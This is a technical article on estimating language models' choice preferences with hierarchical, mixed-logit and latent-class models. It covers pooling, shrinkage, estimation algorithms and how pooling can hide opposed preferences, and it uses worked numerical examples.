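# Hierarchical, latent-class and mixed-logit models of preferences across many language models

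## Language models as respondents in a choice panel

Economists and marketing researchers have long studied preferences by asking people to choose between options, such as two hotels or two bus routes, and using a statistical model to estimate how much weight each person put on price, speed or risk. In the past few years, researchers have put the same kind of question to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. When several language models answer the same questions, researchers must decide how much one's answers should inform the estimate for another. Hierarchical models estimate a shared pattern and each language model's departure from it. Mixed logit applies this idea to choices between options, and latent-class models replace the continuous spread of departures with a few distinct groups. As of late 2026, no published study appears to fit a full mixed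 logit to a panel of different language models, so most of the evidence comes from closely related designs.

### One question, six language models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios. In their sample question, Option A has an expected annual return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, Option B has 12% and 20%, and the model must answer with one letter. To estimate attitudes to risk, they used 400 such questions. They put each question 20 times to the five commercial models, and read the probability of each letter directly from the seven open-weight models. They also repeated every question with the options swapped, because many language models tend to choose whichever comes first.

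The table shows six of the twelve. Its percentages are choice rates calculated from Buchanan and Foster's fitted values, for the sample question and for a riskier variant in which B's standard deviation is 30%.

| Language model | Scale (κ) | Risk aversion (β) | Takes B, sample question | Takes B, riskier variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | over 99% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.393 | 0.004 | 89% | 79% |
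| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 82% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.008 | 71% | 48% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.011 | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.009 | 53% | 49% |

Buchanan and Foster round β to three decimals, so Gemma 2's rate in the riskier variant could be just above 50% instead of just below it.

A subject's utility for an option is a score, a weighted sum of the option's attributes, and the weight on an attribute is its coefficient. The portfolios have two attributes: the expected return μ, and a risk term R equal to the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return. Utility is

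V = μ − βR

so that β is the expected return the subject would give up to avoid one unit of risk. A logit model turns utilities into probabilities. With two options,

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V_B − V_A)))

where κ is the scale, or how consistently the subject picks the option with the higher utility. At a scale of zero every choice is a coin toss.

R is 125 for A and 544 for B, a difference of 419, and B's return is 7 higher. For GPT-4o, B's advantage in utility is therefore 7 − 0.007 × 419, or 4.07. Multiplying by the scale of 0.381 gives 1.55, so the predicted probability that GPT-4o chooses B is 1/(1 + exp(−1.55)), or 0.82.

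Differences in scale are easy to mistake for differences in taste. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 dislike risk about equally, yet on the sample question Gemma chooses B 71% of the time and Llama 53%, and nearly all of that gap comes from scale. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same scale, so their 24-point gap in the riskier variant reflects different attitudes to risk. Choices alone identify only the products κ and κβ. Buchanan and Foster can separate κ from β because they fix the coefficient on return at 1. Kireyev (2026) met the same problem in *PriceBench* when estimating how 28 language models book hotels. Models with a large weight on price tended to have a large weight on quality too, because a consistent chooser gets larger coefficients on everything. Dividing one weight by the other cancels the scale.

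The logit formula is an assumption about noise when applied to people, but part of it is true by construction for language models. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) an internal score. The standard decoding rule divides these scores by a setting called temperature, then converts them into probabilities with exactly this formula. Buchanan and Foster prove the equivalence, but it covers only this last step. The proof doesn't show whether the scores behave like a weighted sum of return and risk with the same weights from one question to the next, which has to be tested empirically. In the seven open-weight models, the two attributes explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in score gaps. The fit to sampled choices was much looser for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a pseudo-R² of 0.43, although that statistic is not directly comparable to those percentages.

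### Three degrees of pooling

Data of this kind form a panel, in which each of several subjects makes many choices. Grouping the choices by subject matters because successive choices by one individual share that individual's peculiarities and are therefore not independent (Salvadé and Hillel, 2025, *Functional effects models*). In their notation, a subject's coefficient is β + u, where β belongs to the whole population and u is the subject's departure from it. The degrees of pooling differ in how they treat u.

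Complete pooling sets every u to zero and fits one set of coefficients to all respondents. If the six language models in the table had each answered the two questions equally often, a completely pooled logit would give a scale of about 0.23 and a risk aversion of about 0.0054. These estimates imply that language models choose B 75% of the time in the sample question and 62% of the time in the riskier one, a pattern that none of the six shows.

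Buchanan and Foster used no pooling: they fitted each of the six language models separately and reported the estimates in a table. These estimates are faithful to each model but give no basis for predicting the preferences of a seventh.

Partial pooling estimates each subject's coefficients together with the distribution they come from, called the mixing distribution in a mixed logit. It would give an average scale and risk aversion, the spread of each across language models, and six individual estimates, each moved partway towards the average. This movement, called shrinkage, is strongest for subjects whose own data are least informative. Gemini's scale has a standard error of 0.192, against 0.046 or less for the others, so with a normal mixing distribution its estimate would fall from 1.04 to about 0.9 while the others would hardly move. Partial pooling would also give a forecast range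 for a seventh language model, but a range based on six cases deserves little trust.

### What counts as a subject

Treating each language model as one subject makes sense when someone has to choose between models. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, sampled preferences over air travel, restaurants and consumer products from nine open-weight models and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the market shares of the same fitness watches and staplers differ depending on which language model does the shopping.

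However, a single model name can cover versions with different preferences. Kireyev estimates willingness to pay for one more point of review score at $107 a night for the full version of GPT-5.4, $222 for the Mini and $500 for the Nano. A researcher who groups all three sizes as "GPT-5.4" averages over a nearly fivefold difference. Updates can also put different versions under the same name over time, which is presumably why Buchanan and Foster included only language models with stable version identifiers.

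The subject can also be a persona, a description in the prompt of someone the language model should imitate or serve. For instance, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) told shopping agents that the user "is on a tight budget". The spread of price coefficients across personas measures how strongly one language model reacts to descriptions of people, and it need not match the spread among the people described. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews evidence that language models follow personas inconsistently and sometimes produce stereotypes.

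A prompt condition can play the same role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares five deployment contexts within a single language model, using paired choices among 15 countries on six traits. For Llama 3.3 (70B), 22 of the 60 comparisons between contexts showed a difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and Goethals found in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) that putting a question in the first person could by itself alter a decision considerably. This seems to conflict with Huang and Diggans's result, but the tasks differ, and probably neither finding generalises far. Researchers who use only one wording in a panel cannot separate a language model's tastes from its reaction to that wording.

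The smallest unit that can be treated as a respondent is one sampled run. *Artificial Finance* (2025) describes 100 trials per language model, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others. Differences between such runs are sampling noise, unless an early answer within a run steers the later ones. On some questions, the answers hardly varied. Fitting individual coefficients to 100 runs of this sort would treat sampling noise as differences in preference between individuals.

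In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took 14 dilemmas that human participants had already answered, each about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and put the whole set to each language model 60 times. Within a run, the model could see its earlier answers. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority choice. Among repeated runs of one model, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human figure reflects differences between people, while the model figures reflect variation between runs of the same model, so disagreement has a different meaning in each case. The models also disagreed substantially with each other on one point. When the patients differed only in their number of dependent family members, GPT-4o favoured the patient with more dependents and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

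### Panels of people and panels of language models

These statistical methods were developed on human data. Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, from the early 1970s, gave everyone the same coefficients. Mixed logit let the coefficients vary across people. In 2000, McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model (one in which subjects maximise utility plus a random term) arbitrarily closely. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) carries this result over to the training of language models on human preferences. The theorem establishes what mixed logit can represent when the analyst is free to choose the mixing distribution, but it does not guarantee that data from a handful of subjects will reveal which distribution is right.

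Marketing researchers came to the same structure because they wanted estimates for particular households. Peter Rossi, Robert McCulloch and Greg Allenby worked from purchase histories in the 1990s, and Allenby and Rossi's hierarchical Bayesian approach of 1999 became a standard reference. Its outline has changed little. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025) gives each buyer a logit with personal coefficients, assumes those coefficients are normally distributed across buyers, and puts priors on the mean and covariance of that distribution.

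These models address a shortage of choices per person. When each person makes only a few choices, separate estimates are unreliable, and Salvadé and Hillel note that adding more people does not solve the problem, because each new person adds parameters to estimate. It does help to use information from the rest of the panel when estimating each person's preferences.

Language-model panels have few respondents and many choices from each, nearly the opposite of a typical human panel. Cherep and colleagues ran both kinds of panel on the same 50 pairs of products. Thirty people made 50 choices each, for a total of 1,500, while each of 17 language models faced 1,500 configurations by itself. Kireyev collected up to 7,200 choices from each of 28 language models. With that much data, the coefficients estimated from a language model's own choices are usually precise, so shrinkage improves them little.

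A large number of choices can contain less information than it appears to, because repeats of one question can add almost nothing. In a logit model, the information in an answer is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing one of two options. A question that a language model answers the same way 99 times in 100 therefore carries about a twenty-fifth of the information of one that splits evenly. New questions help more, preferably ones near the point of indifference.

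Subjects are the scarcer resource. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a reanalysis that treats six language models as a sample from a wider population, but it reports that the estimate of the variance between them is very imprecise. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how language models translate words under conflicting rules, tried to give each language model its own coefficients, but the fits were singular, meaning that the estimated variances collapsed to zero or the correlations went to their limits. Reusens and colleagues also observe that leading systems share much of their training text and have similar architectures and alignment procedures, so twelve of them may amount to fewer than twelve independent cases. How many fewer is unclear and may depend on the preference being studied. Kireyev found that two language models from one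 provider were no more alike in their hotel-brand preferences than two from different providers.

With language models, the case for partial pooling therefore depends less on improving noisy individual estimates than it does with people, and more on describing the population or estimating cells with little data. *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance across languages, uses it for the second purpose. It covers only 7 language models, but also about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, with one observation for each combination of the three. Estimating hundreds of pairwise interactions without shrinkage would have overfitted the data, and shrinkage pulled the poorly supported ones towards zero. A preference study has the same problem once it crosses its language models with many personas, contexts or types of question.

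## How pooled choice models separate shared from individual values

A mixed logit starts from the probability of everything that one subject chose. Suppose that subject n, a language model, answers T questions, and let β stand for its coefficients, one number per attribute. For any given β, the logit formula supplies the probability of each answer, and the probability of the whole sequence is their product:

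S_n(β) = P_n1(β) × P_n2(β) × … × P_nT(β)

Here P_nt(β) is the logit probability of the option that subject n chose in question t. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the subject's answers are independent for a given β. Asking each question in a fresh session ensures this, but the answers may not be independent if a language model can see its earlier ones.

Nobody observes β, so the mixed logit averages S_n over all the values that β could take, weighting each value by how common it is among subjects:

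L_n(b, Ω) = ∫ S_n(β) f(β | b, Ω) dβ

The function f is the mixing distribution, usually normal. Its mean b contains the average coefficients. Its covariance matrix Ω has the variance of each coefficient across subjects on the diagonal and the covariances between coefficients elsewhere. The likelihood of the panel is the product of L_n over all subjects. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) defines the mixed logit for a single decision and extends it to repeated decisions by mixing over a product of logits, as above. *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* (Revelt and Train, 1998) had already applied this method to households' appliance choices to account for the correlation between choices by the same customer.

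### Averaging over subjects or over choices

With panel data, where each individual gives several answers, the probabilities of an individual's answers must be multiplied together before averaging over β, as Helveston (2022) explains in a paper on *logitr*, software for fitting these models. Averaging first would give every answer its own β, as if each came from a different language model.

Suppose half the language models in a panel pick the safer of two options 90% of the time, and the other half pick it 10% of the time. One model from the panel picks the safer option in all ten questions. Averaging per subject gives this record a probability of (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰)/2, or 0.17. Averaging per choice gives 0.5 for each question and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, for all ten. The per-choice version fits no better than a logit in which every language model is indifferent, so it cannot show that the panel contains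 two groups. When the questions vary in their attributes, the shape of the choice curve still gives some information about the spread of β. But the best evidence for lasting differences between subjects is each subject's consistency across questions, which per-choice averaging discards.

Schmidt (2026), in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, simulated 20 shoppers who chose among five products in each of 2 to 800 product categories, and used a per-choice mixed logit as a benchmark. The benchmark's error in predicting choice probabilities stayed at roughly 0.17 regardless of the number of categories, and doubling the number of shoppers did not reduce it. A second method builds each price sensitivity from hidden traits of the shopper and the product, and links all of a shopper's choices. Its error fell from 0.376 to 0.141 as the number of categories grew. Schmidt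 notes that the benchmark does not account jointly for repeated choices by one person. She also notes that she generated the data from the second method's own structure, so per-choice averaging is probably only part of the explanation for the difference.

MixDPO, the mixed logit that Imai and colleagues built for training language models, also averages per choice. It learns a distribution of preference strength, which plays the role of scale, and averages over it separately for each human comparison. The learned distribution describes how strength varies across comparisons but doesn't assign a strength to any particular annotator, although one of their datasets has more than 1,500 annotators. This is reasonable for training one language model without annotator labels, but a researcher who wants to know how subjects differ needs the per-subject form.

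### Estimation by simulated maximum likelihood

The integral in L_n has no exact solution, so software approximates it with random draws:

1. Choose starting values for b and Ω, for example the coefficients of a completely pooled logit and some small variances.
2. For each subject, draw R values of β from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. For each draw, compute the probability of the subject's whole sequence of choices, S_n(β).
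4. Average the R results. This average is the simulated L_n.
5. Take the logarithm of each subject's average and add the logarithms up.
6. Move b and Ω in the direction that raises the total, and repeat from step 2 with the same underlying random numbers until no move raises it further.

The log-likelihood of a mixed logit can have several peaks, unlike that of an ordinary logit, which has only one, so Helveston recommends running the search from many random starting points. Analysts often use about 50 simulation draws while choosing a specification and several hundred for the final fit. Akinc and Vandebroek, in *Estimating the mixed logit model by maximum simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes*, found that the type and number of draws had a big effect on the estimates.

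Panels of language models make step 4 harder than surveys of people do. When a person gives a dozen answers, many values of β remain plausible, and a good share of the draws from the population land among them. Suppose instead that a language model gives 2,000 answers, which fix each coefficient to within a standard error of 0.05, in a population whose standard deviation is 0.5. Even if the model is at the centre of the population, only about 16% of draws land within two standard errors of its estimate on any one coefficient. With five independent coefficients, about one draw in 10,000 does so on all five. A thousand draws would most likely include none, and the simulated likelihood would then depend on whichever poorly fitting draw came closest.

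Once b and Ω are known, the same draws yield an estimate for each subject. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, give the density of one subject's coefficients in the light of its choices:

g_n(β) = S_n(β) f(β | b, Ω) / L_n(b, Ω)

To find its mean, the analyst averages the draws, weighting each by how well it predicts the subject's choices. Huber and Train interpret this number in two ways. It is the average coefficient among all the subjects who would have given the same answers to the same questions. It is also an estimate of this particular subject's coefficient, which becomes exact as the number of varied questions grows. With few choices, only the first interpretation is safe. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2014), a set of teaching slides, adds that Bayesian estimates for individuals are the same kind of conditional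 average, "despite claims to the contrary".

### Estimation by hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes uses the same choice probabilities and the same mixing distribution, but it treats b and Ω as uncertain quantities with prior distributions of their own. Instead of searching for a peak, the software draws a long series of plausible values for all the unknowns. The standard method, Gibbs sampling, draws one block of unknowns at a time while holding the others at their latest values:

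1. Draw b from a normal distribution centred on the average of the subjects' current coefficients, with covariance Ω/N, where N is the number of subjects.
2. Draw Ω from a distribution that depends on how widely the subjects' current coefficients scatter around b. With the usual prior, this is an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for covariance matrices.
3. For each subject, propose a small random change to its β. Compute S_n(β) × f(β | b, Ω) at the new value and at the old one. Accept the change if the new value scores higher. If it scores lower, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
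4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early rounds, and average the rest.

The third step combines shared and individual information. S_n(β) is larger for coefficients that better explain this subject's answers, and f is larger for coefficients that are more common in the population. Because each proposal starts from the subject's current value, the sampler searches near values that the subject's data support and avoids the shortage of useful draws that affects the simulated likelihood.

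Huber and Train ran both methods on 361 electricity customers, each of whom had chosen among four suppliers 12 times. They fitted 11 of each customer's choices and predicted the twelfth. Across customers, the two sets of individual price coefficients correlated at 0.975, and the other coefficients correlated even more closely. The Bayesian estimates predicted 71% of the held-out choices and the classical ones 72%. The results agree because both methods use the same density g_n for an individual and differ only in the values of b and Ω used in it, which were bound to be close with 361 subjects.

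With only six or twelve language models, the prior on Ω can substantially affect the estimates. Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, write out the update for a common choice of prior, which counts for as many subjects as there are coefficients. With five coefficients, the prior supplies 5 parts in 366 when there are 361 customers but 5 parts in 11 when there are six language models, so nearly half of the estimated spread then comes from the analyst's assumption. Becker and colleagues used a more flexible prior in their own fits to weaken this influence, and Akinc and Vandebroek focused their comparison on the prior for the covariance matrix. A researcher with a small panel should at least refit with two or three different priors and report how much the spread changes.

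The practical differences between the methods are smaller. Huber and Train note that a full covariance matrix slows classical estimation sharply and Bayesian estimation only moderately, while the classical method makes it easier to try mixing distributions other than the normal. Much current software replaces the Gibbs cycle with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses the slope of the posterior to update all the unknowns together. Pillai and Chandrawat (2025), in *What is in a Price?*, tested it on 300 simulated respondents, each making 20 choices between iPhones. The estimated average value of a better camera was $199 (95% interval $191 to $207), and the true value was $200. The simulated tastes followed normal distributions and the fitted model used a normal mixing distribution, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Sampling can be slow. With 20 shoppers and 800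 categories, Schmidt's sampler needed more than two hours to fit the hidden-trait method. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, took under two minutes but had a larger prediction error (0.183 against 0.141).

### Reading the mean, the spread and the covariances

Suppose a panel of language models books hotels, and the coefficient on free cancellation has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented but plausible values). If two hotels differ only in free cancellation, a language model with the mean coefficient picks the one that offers it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 60%. The mean weights every language model equally, regardless of how many people use it, so it does not describe the bookings a typical user would get.

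The standard deviation measures how much the language models disagree. Under a normal distribution with these values, 21% of them would have a negative coefficient, meaning they would prefer hotels without free cancellation. That 21% may be a real minority, or it may only reflect the normal curve's long tail. Where a negative coefficient makes no sense, analysts often use a lognormal distribution, which keeps every subject's coefficient on the same side of zero.

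The number of language models limits how precisely we can estimate both the mean and the standard deviation. In the first Gibbs step, the variance of the mean never falls below Ω/N. If six models vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of their mean is at least 0.20, whether each has answered 20 questions or 20,000. With 28 models it is at least 0.09. The estimated standard deviation is uncertain by roughly a third with six models and by about 14% with 28.

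Covariances show which preferences go together. A positive covariance between the taste for free cancellation and the taste for breakfast could mean that some language models care more about comfort in general. It could equally reflect differences in scale. Helveston's remedy is to write utility as

V = λ(ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … − price)

where λ is the scale and each ω is the amount of money that the subject would give up for one more unit of an attribute. Buchanan and Foster's formula for portfolios has the same form, with expected return in place of money. The mixing distribution then applies to ω directly, and differences in consistency go into λ.

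The alternative, estimating ordinary coefficients and dividing by the price coefficient afterwards, can give badly wrong results. If both coefficients follow normal distributions, some subjects have a price coefficient near zero, and the ratio has infinite variance. In Helveston's yogurt-purchase example, letting the price coefficient vary in this way raised the variance of willingness to pay for one brand a hundredfold. When he estimated ω directly, its distribution hardly changed whatever he assumed about λ. He adds that neither form has proved systematically better at predicting choices, so the case for estimating ω directly rests on how easily the results can be interpreted.

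### The shrinkage weight

A simplified case shows how a pooled fit divides the credit between the group and the individual. Take one coefficient. Let y be the estimate from a single language model's own choices and s its standard error. Let b be the group mean and τ the standard deviation of the true coefficients across language models. If the errors and the true coefficients both follow normal distributions, the density of the language model's true coefficient β is proportional to

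exp(−(y − β)²/2s²) × exp(−(β − b)²/2τ²)

The first factor falls as β moves away from the language model's own data, and the second falls as β moves away from the group. Their product peaks where the two pulls balance:

(y − β)/s² = (β − b)/τ²

Solving for β gives the pooled estimate:

β̂ = b + w(y − b), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the gap between the group mean and the subject's own estimate that remains after pooling. In the hotel example, b is 0.4 and τ is 0.5. Suppose one language model's own choices give an estimate of 2.0. The table shows its pooled estimate, assuming each new question is as informative as the earlier ones, so that s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

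| Choices | Standard error s | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 80 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

An estimate based only on 20 choices by one language model implies that it picks the hotel with free cancellation 88% of the time. Pooling data across models lowers this to 77%. With 2,000 choices from that model, pooling makes almost no difference.

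How far an estimate moves toward the group mean depends on the size of s relative to τ, and a large number of choices does not always make s smaller than τ. If the panel consisted of near-identical releases whose true coefficients had a standard deviation (τ) of 0.05, the estimate for a language model with 2,000 choices and a standard error (s) of 0.05 would still move halfway to the group mean. This movement would be right, because half of the variance between the separate estimates would be noise.

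The same arithmetic gives an estimate of τ. Separate estimates vary both because the language models differ and because each estimate has sampling error, so their variance is about τ² + s², and subtracting s² leaves τ². With τ and s both at 0.5, the separate estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71, which overstates the real disagreement of 0.5. The pooled estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35, which understates it. A researcher who wants to report how much the language models differ should therefore report τ, not the spread of either set of estimates. When the separate estimates vary no more than their standard errors imply, the subtraction gives zero or less, so τ is estimated as zero and every language model receives the group mean.

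With several coefficients, w becomes a matrix, and Becker and colleagues give the full formula. Covariances between coefficients then let the estimate for one attribute affect the estimate for another. If language models that value free cancellation also tend to value breakfast, a precise estimate of a model's cancellation coefficient shifts an imprecise estimate of its breakfast coefficient.

### Latent classes

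McFadden and Train treat the latent-class model as the special case of a mixed logit in which the mixing distribution has finite support, meaning that only a limited number of coefficient vectors are possible. The integral becomes a sum over C classes:

L_n = π₁S_n(β₁) + π₂S_n(β₂) + … + π_C S_n(β_C)

Here π_c is the share of subjects in class c, and β_c holds the coefficients that all its members have in common. S_n is again the product over all of a subject's choices, so a subject belongs to one class throughout. The analyst fixes the number of classes, C, in advance, usually after comparing fits for different values.

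If the classes were known, estimating each one's coefficients would be an ordinary logit problem. If the coefficients were known, Bayes' rule would show which class each subject probably belongs to. The expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the shares and at the coefficients of each class.
2. Expectation step: for each subject and class, compute the posterior probability of membership, h_nc = π_c S_n(β_c) / L_n.
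3. Maximisation step: set each share π_c to the average of h_nc over subjects. Then refit a logit for each class on everyone's choices, with subject n's choices weighted by h_nc.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so here too the analyst should run it from many different starting guesses.

In a simple example of the expectation step, two classes are equally common. Members of class A choose option 1 with probability 0.8, and members of class B choose it with probability 0.4. If a language model picks option 1 in 7 of 10 questions, each of those picks doubles the odds that it belongs to class A (0.8/0.4), and each of the other three picks divides the odds by three (0.2/0.6). The odds start even because the classes are equally common, and they end at 2⁷/3³, or about 4.7 to 1. The posterior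 probability that the language model belongs to class A is therefore about 0.83.

If we add a second language model that picks option 1 only 3 times in 10, its probability of belonging to class A is 0.004. In the maximisation step, the share of class A becomes the average of 0.83 and 0.004, or 0.41. The estimated probability of picking option 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.70 in class A, where the first language model's choices carry most of the weight, and from 0.4 to 0.36 in class B, where the second's do. Further rounds would change these numbers again, by less each time.

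When each subject makes many choices, near-certain posterior membership is weak evidence that a panel of language models falls into separate types. If the first language model had picked option 1 in 70 questions out of 100, the odds on class A would be 4.7 to the tenth power, or more than five million to one, even though a rate of 70% matches neither class. The posterior shows only which of the listed classes fits better. With thousands of choices, it will be close to 0 or 1 for almost any subject, including one that belongs in none of them.

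With five attributes, a latent-class model with two classes has 11 parameters, while a mixed logit with a full covariance matrix has 20. McFadden and Train cite simulation studies in which a few classes captured quite complex patterns of taste. A mixed logit can place a language model anywhere along the range of values, whereas a latent-class estimate for an individual language model is always a weighted average of the class values. With many choices, that average almost equals one class's coefficients, and the estimates no longer show any remaining differences between members of that class.

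### Adding levels for developers, personas and prompts

So far each subject has had a single β. A panel of language models usually has more structure than that: several versions from one developer, several personas for each version and several wordings for each persona. A hierarchical model can give each of these its own departure from the average:

β = b + developer + language model + persona + (language model × persona) + wording

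Each term after b has a mean of zero and an estimated variance. A language model's term is its departure from its developer's average. A persona's term is the same shift it causes in every language model, and the product term is the extra shift it causes in a particular one. Personas need both terms because all the language models usually receive the same persona descriptions. Each wording here is specific to one language model and persona, but if every language model received the same set of wordings, wording would need two terms as well.

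| Pattern in the choices | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Every language model prefers cheaper hotels | Mean b |
| All of one developer's language models weigh price more heavily than others do | Developer |
| One version weighs price more heavily than its developer's other versions | Language model |
| A "tight budget" persona makes every language model more sensitive to price | Persona |
| That persona changes one language model far more than the rest | Language model × persona |
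| Rephrasing the request changes the weight on price | Wording |
| The same prompt, sent again, produces a different choice | Logit noise, outside β |

Becker and colleagues worked out the estimation for people whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next. In their model each choice situation has its own coefficients, which scatter around the person's average, and the averages scatter around the population mean. Adapted to wordings within a language model, the likelihood for one subject contains one integral inside another:

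L_n = ∫ [ ∏_m ∫ S_nm(η) h(η | ζ) dη ] f(ζ) dζ

The outer variable ζ is the language model's average coefficient vector. The inner variable η is that model's coefficient vector under wording m, and S_nm is the product over the questions asked with that wording. The distribution h describes the spread across wordings, and f describes the spread across language models. Becker and colleagues fit their version with a Gibbs sampler that has two extra steps, one for the coefficients of each occasion and one for their spread. Leaving out the inner level biased the estimates and worsened the fit in simulated data with both kinds of variation. It also worsened the fit to real travel choices recorded by GPS.

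For language models, the inner level can change how much to trust an individual estimate. Suppose the model whose own estimate was 2.0 after 2,000 choices was asked every question in the same wording. If coefficients vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3, that variation adds 0.3² to the error variance, and asking more questions in the same wording will not remove it. The weight w drops from 0.99 to 0.73, and the pooled estimate from 1.98 to 1.57. Spreading the 2,000 questions over ten wordings would raise w to 0.96.

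With a developer level, a language model's estimate shrinks toward its developer's average instead of the overall mean. If the language model with 20 choices comes from a developer whose other versions average 1.6, and versions from one developer vary by 0.3, its estimate moves from 2.0 to about 1.7. Without the developer level, it moved to 1.2. The extra level helps only if developers differ, and they did not seem to in Kireyev's hotel-brand data. If the fitted variance between developers were close to zero, every language model's estimate would again shrink toward the overall mean.

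An analyst can separate two levels only if units at the upper level contain several units of the lower one. With one version per developer, the developer's effect can't be distinguished from the version's, and with one wording, the effect of that wording becomes part of the estimate for the language model or the persona. The top level usually has the fewest units. For example, a panel of 20 language models from four developers provides 20 cases for estimating the spread across versions, but only four for estimating the spread across developers.

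## How pooling can hide real differences

Suppose ten language models choose between pairs of tax policies that differ only in how much income they redistribute. In this invented example, eight models have a coefficient of +1.5 per step of redistribution, and the other two have −1.5. When the policies are one step apart, the eight each pick the more redistributive one 82% of the time, and the other two each pick it 18% of the time. A pooled fit can hide this sharp disagreement and make all ten models appear to have mild, similar views.

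### Opposed preferences that average out

Complete pooling fits one coefficient to the panel's overall rate, which is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 69%. That coefficient is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80, and it describes a moderate supporter of redistribution, although no model in the panel is one. For policies three steps apart, it predicts 92% when the true rate is 79%, because the two dissenters reject redistribution almost every time. If the panel split five against five, the pooled coefficient would be zero, the same as for a panel of indifferent models.

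With long panels, a mixed logit with a normal mixing distribution recovers the right mean (0.9) and standard deviation (1.2). It also gets the share of dissenters nearly right, estimating 23% when the true share is 20%, but it gets the strength of the language models' preferences wrong. The fitted normal distribution puts about 37% of its mass between 0 and 1.2, where there are no language models, and only 4% below −1.2, where two out of ten language models lie.

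A latent-class model with two classes fits this panel exactly. It would fit less well if the eight supporters' coefficients ranged from 0.8 to 2.2, since all members of a class share the same coefficients. A mixture of normals handles that case by giving each group its own mean and spread, but two dissenters are too few to estimate a spread. Even their 20% share has a standard error of 13 percentage points if the ten models are a random sample from a wider population.

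Estimating the shape of the mixing distribution from the data requires even more subjects. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2026), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, tried this on choices by about 300 travellers and 1,700 survey respondents, using a distribution over 5,000 points. The log-likelihood was 71 points higher than an ordinary mixed logit's in one dataset and 165 points higher in the other, with 48 and 66 extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was better for the simpler shape both times. Data from a dozen language models would support a far less detailed shape.

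When each language model has answered many varied questions, the analyst can plot the separate estimates, and the two groups will be obvious. Kessels, Jones and Goos recommend a version of this for human respondents in *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation*. In their simulations, separate fits sometimes recovered market segments better than hierarchical Bayes with a normal distribution did.

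Opposed preferences can also cancel within a single language model. If its coefficient is +1.5 under half the prompt wordings and −1.5 under the other half, a fit with one coefficient per language model returns zero. Adding a level for wordings would reveal the variation, but a normal distribution at that level would peak near zero, between the two groups. *Uncovering the link between intra-individual heterogeneity and variety seeking* (Song, Hess and Dekker, 2022) uses latent classes both across and within respondents, partly because this takes less computation than two layers of continuous distributions.

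### Outliers pulled towards the group

Shrinkage can hide a single unusual language model even when the rest of the fit is sound. The table shows this for one of the two dissenters, assuming its own estimate is exactly −1.5 and that every question has a one-step gap. The group mean is 0.9. The last two columns use different values of τ, the assumed spread across language models.

| Questions answered | Standard error | Pooled estimate, τ = 1.2 | Pooled estimate, τ = 0.3 |
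|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | −0.34 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.58 | −1.05 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.18 | −1.45 | −0.85 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | −1.49 | −1.41 |

With 20 questions and the correct spread, the estimate is too mild but has the right sign. With a spread of 0.3, an opponent of redistribution is estimated to be a mild supporter.

τ, the standard deviation across language models, can be set too low because a small panel is given a tight prior or because outliers are rare. Suppose 27 models vary around a common value with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a twenty-eighth lies 2.4 away from it. The standard deviation of all 28 is about 0.53. Using that value for τ leaves too much noise in the estimates for the 27, but still pulls the outlier too far toward the group mean. After 20 questions, the outlier's estimate keeps only 46% of its distance from that mean.

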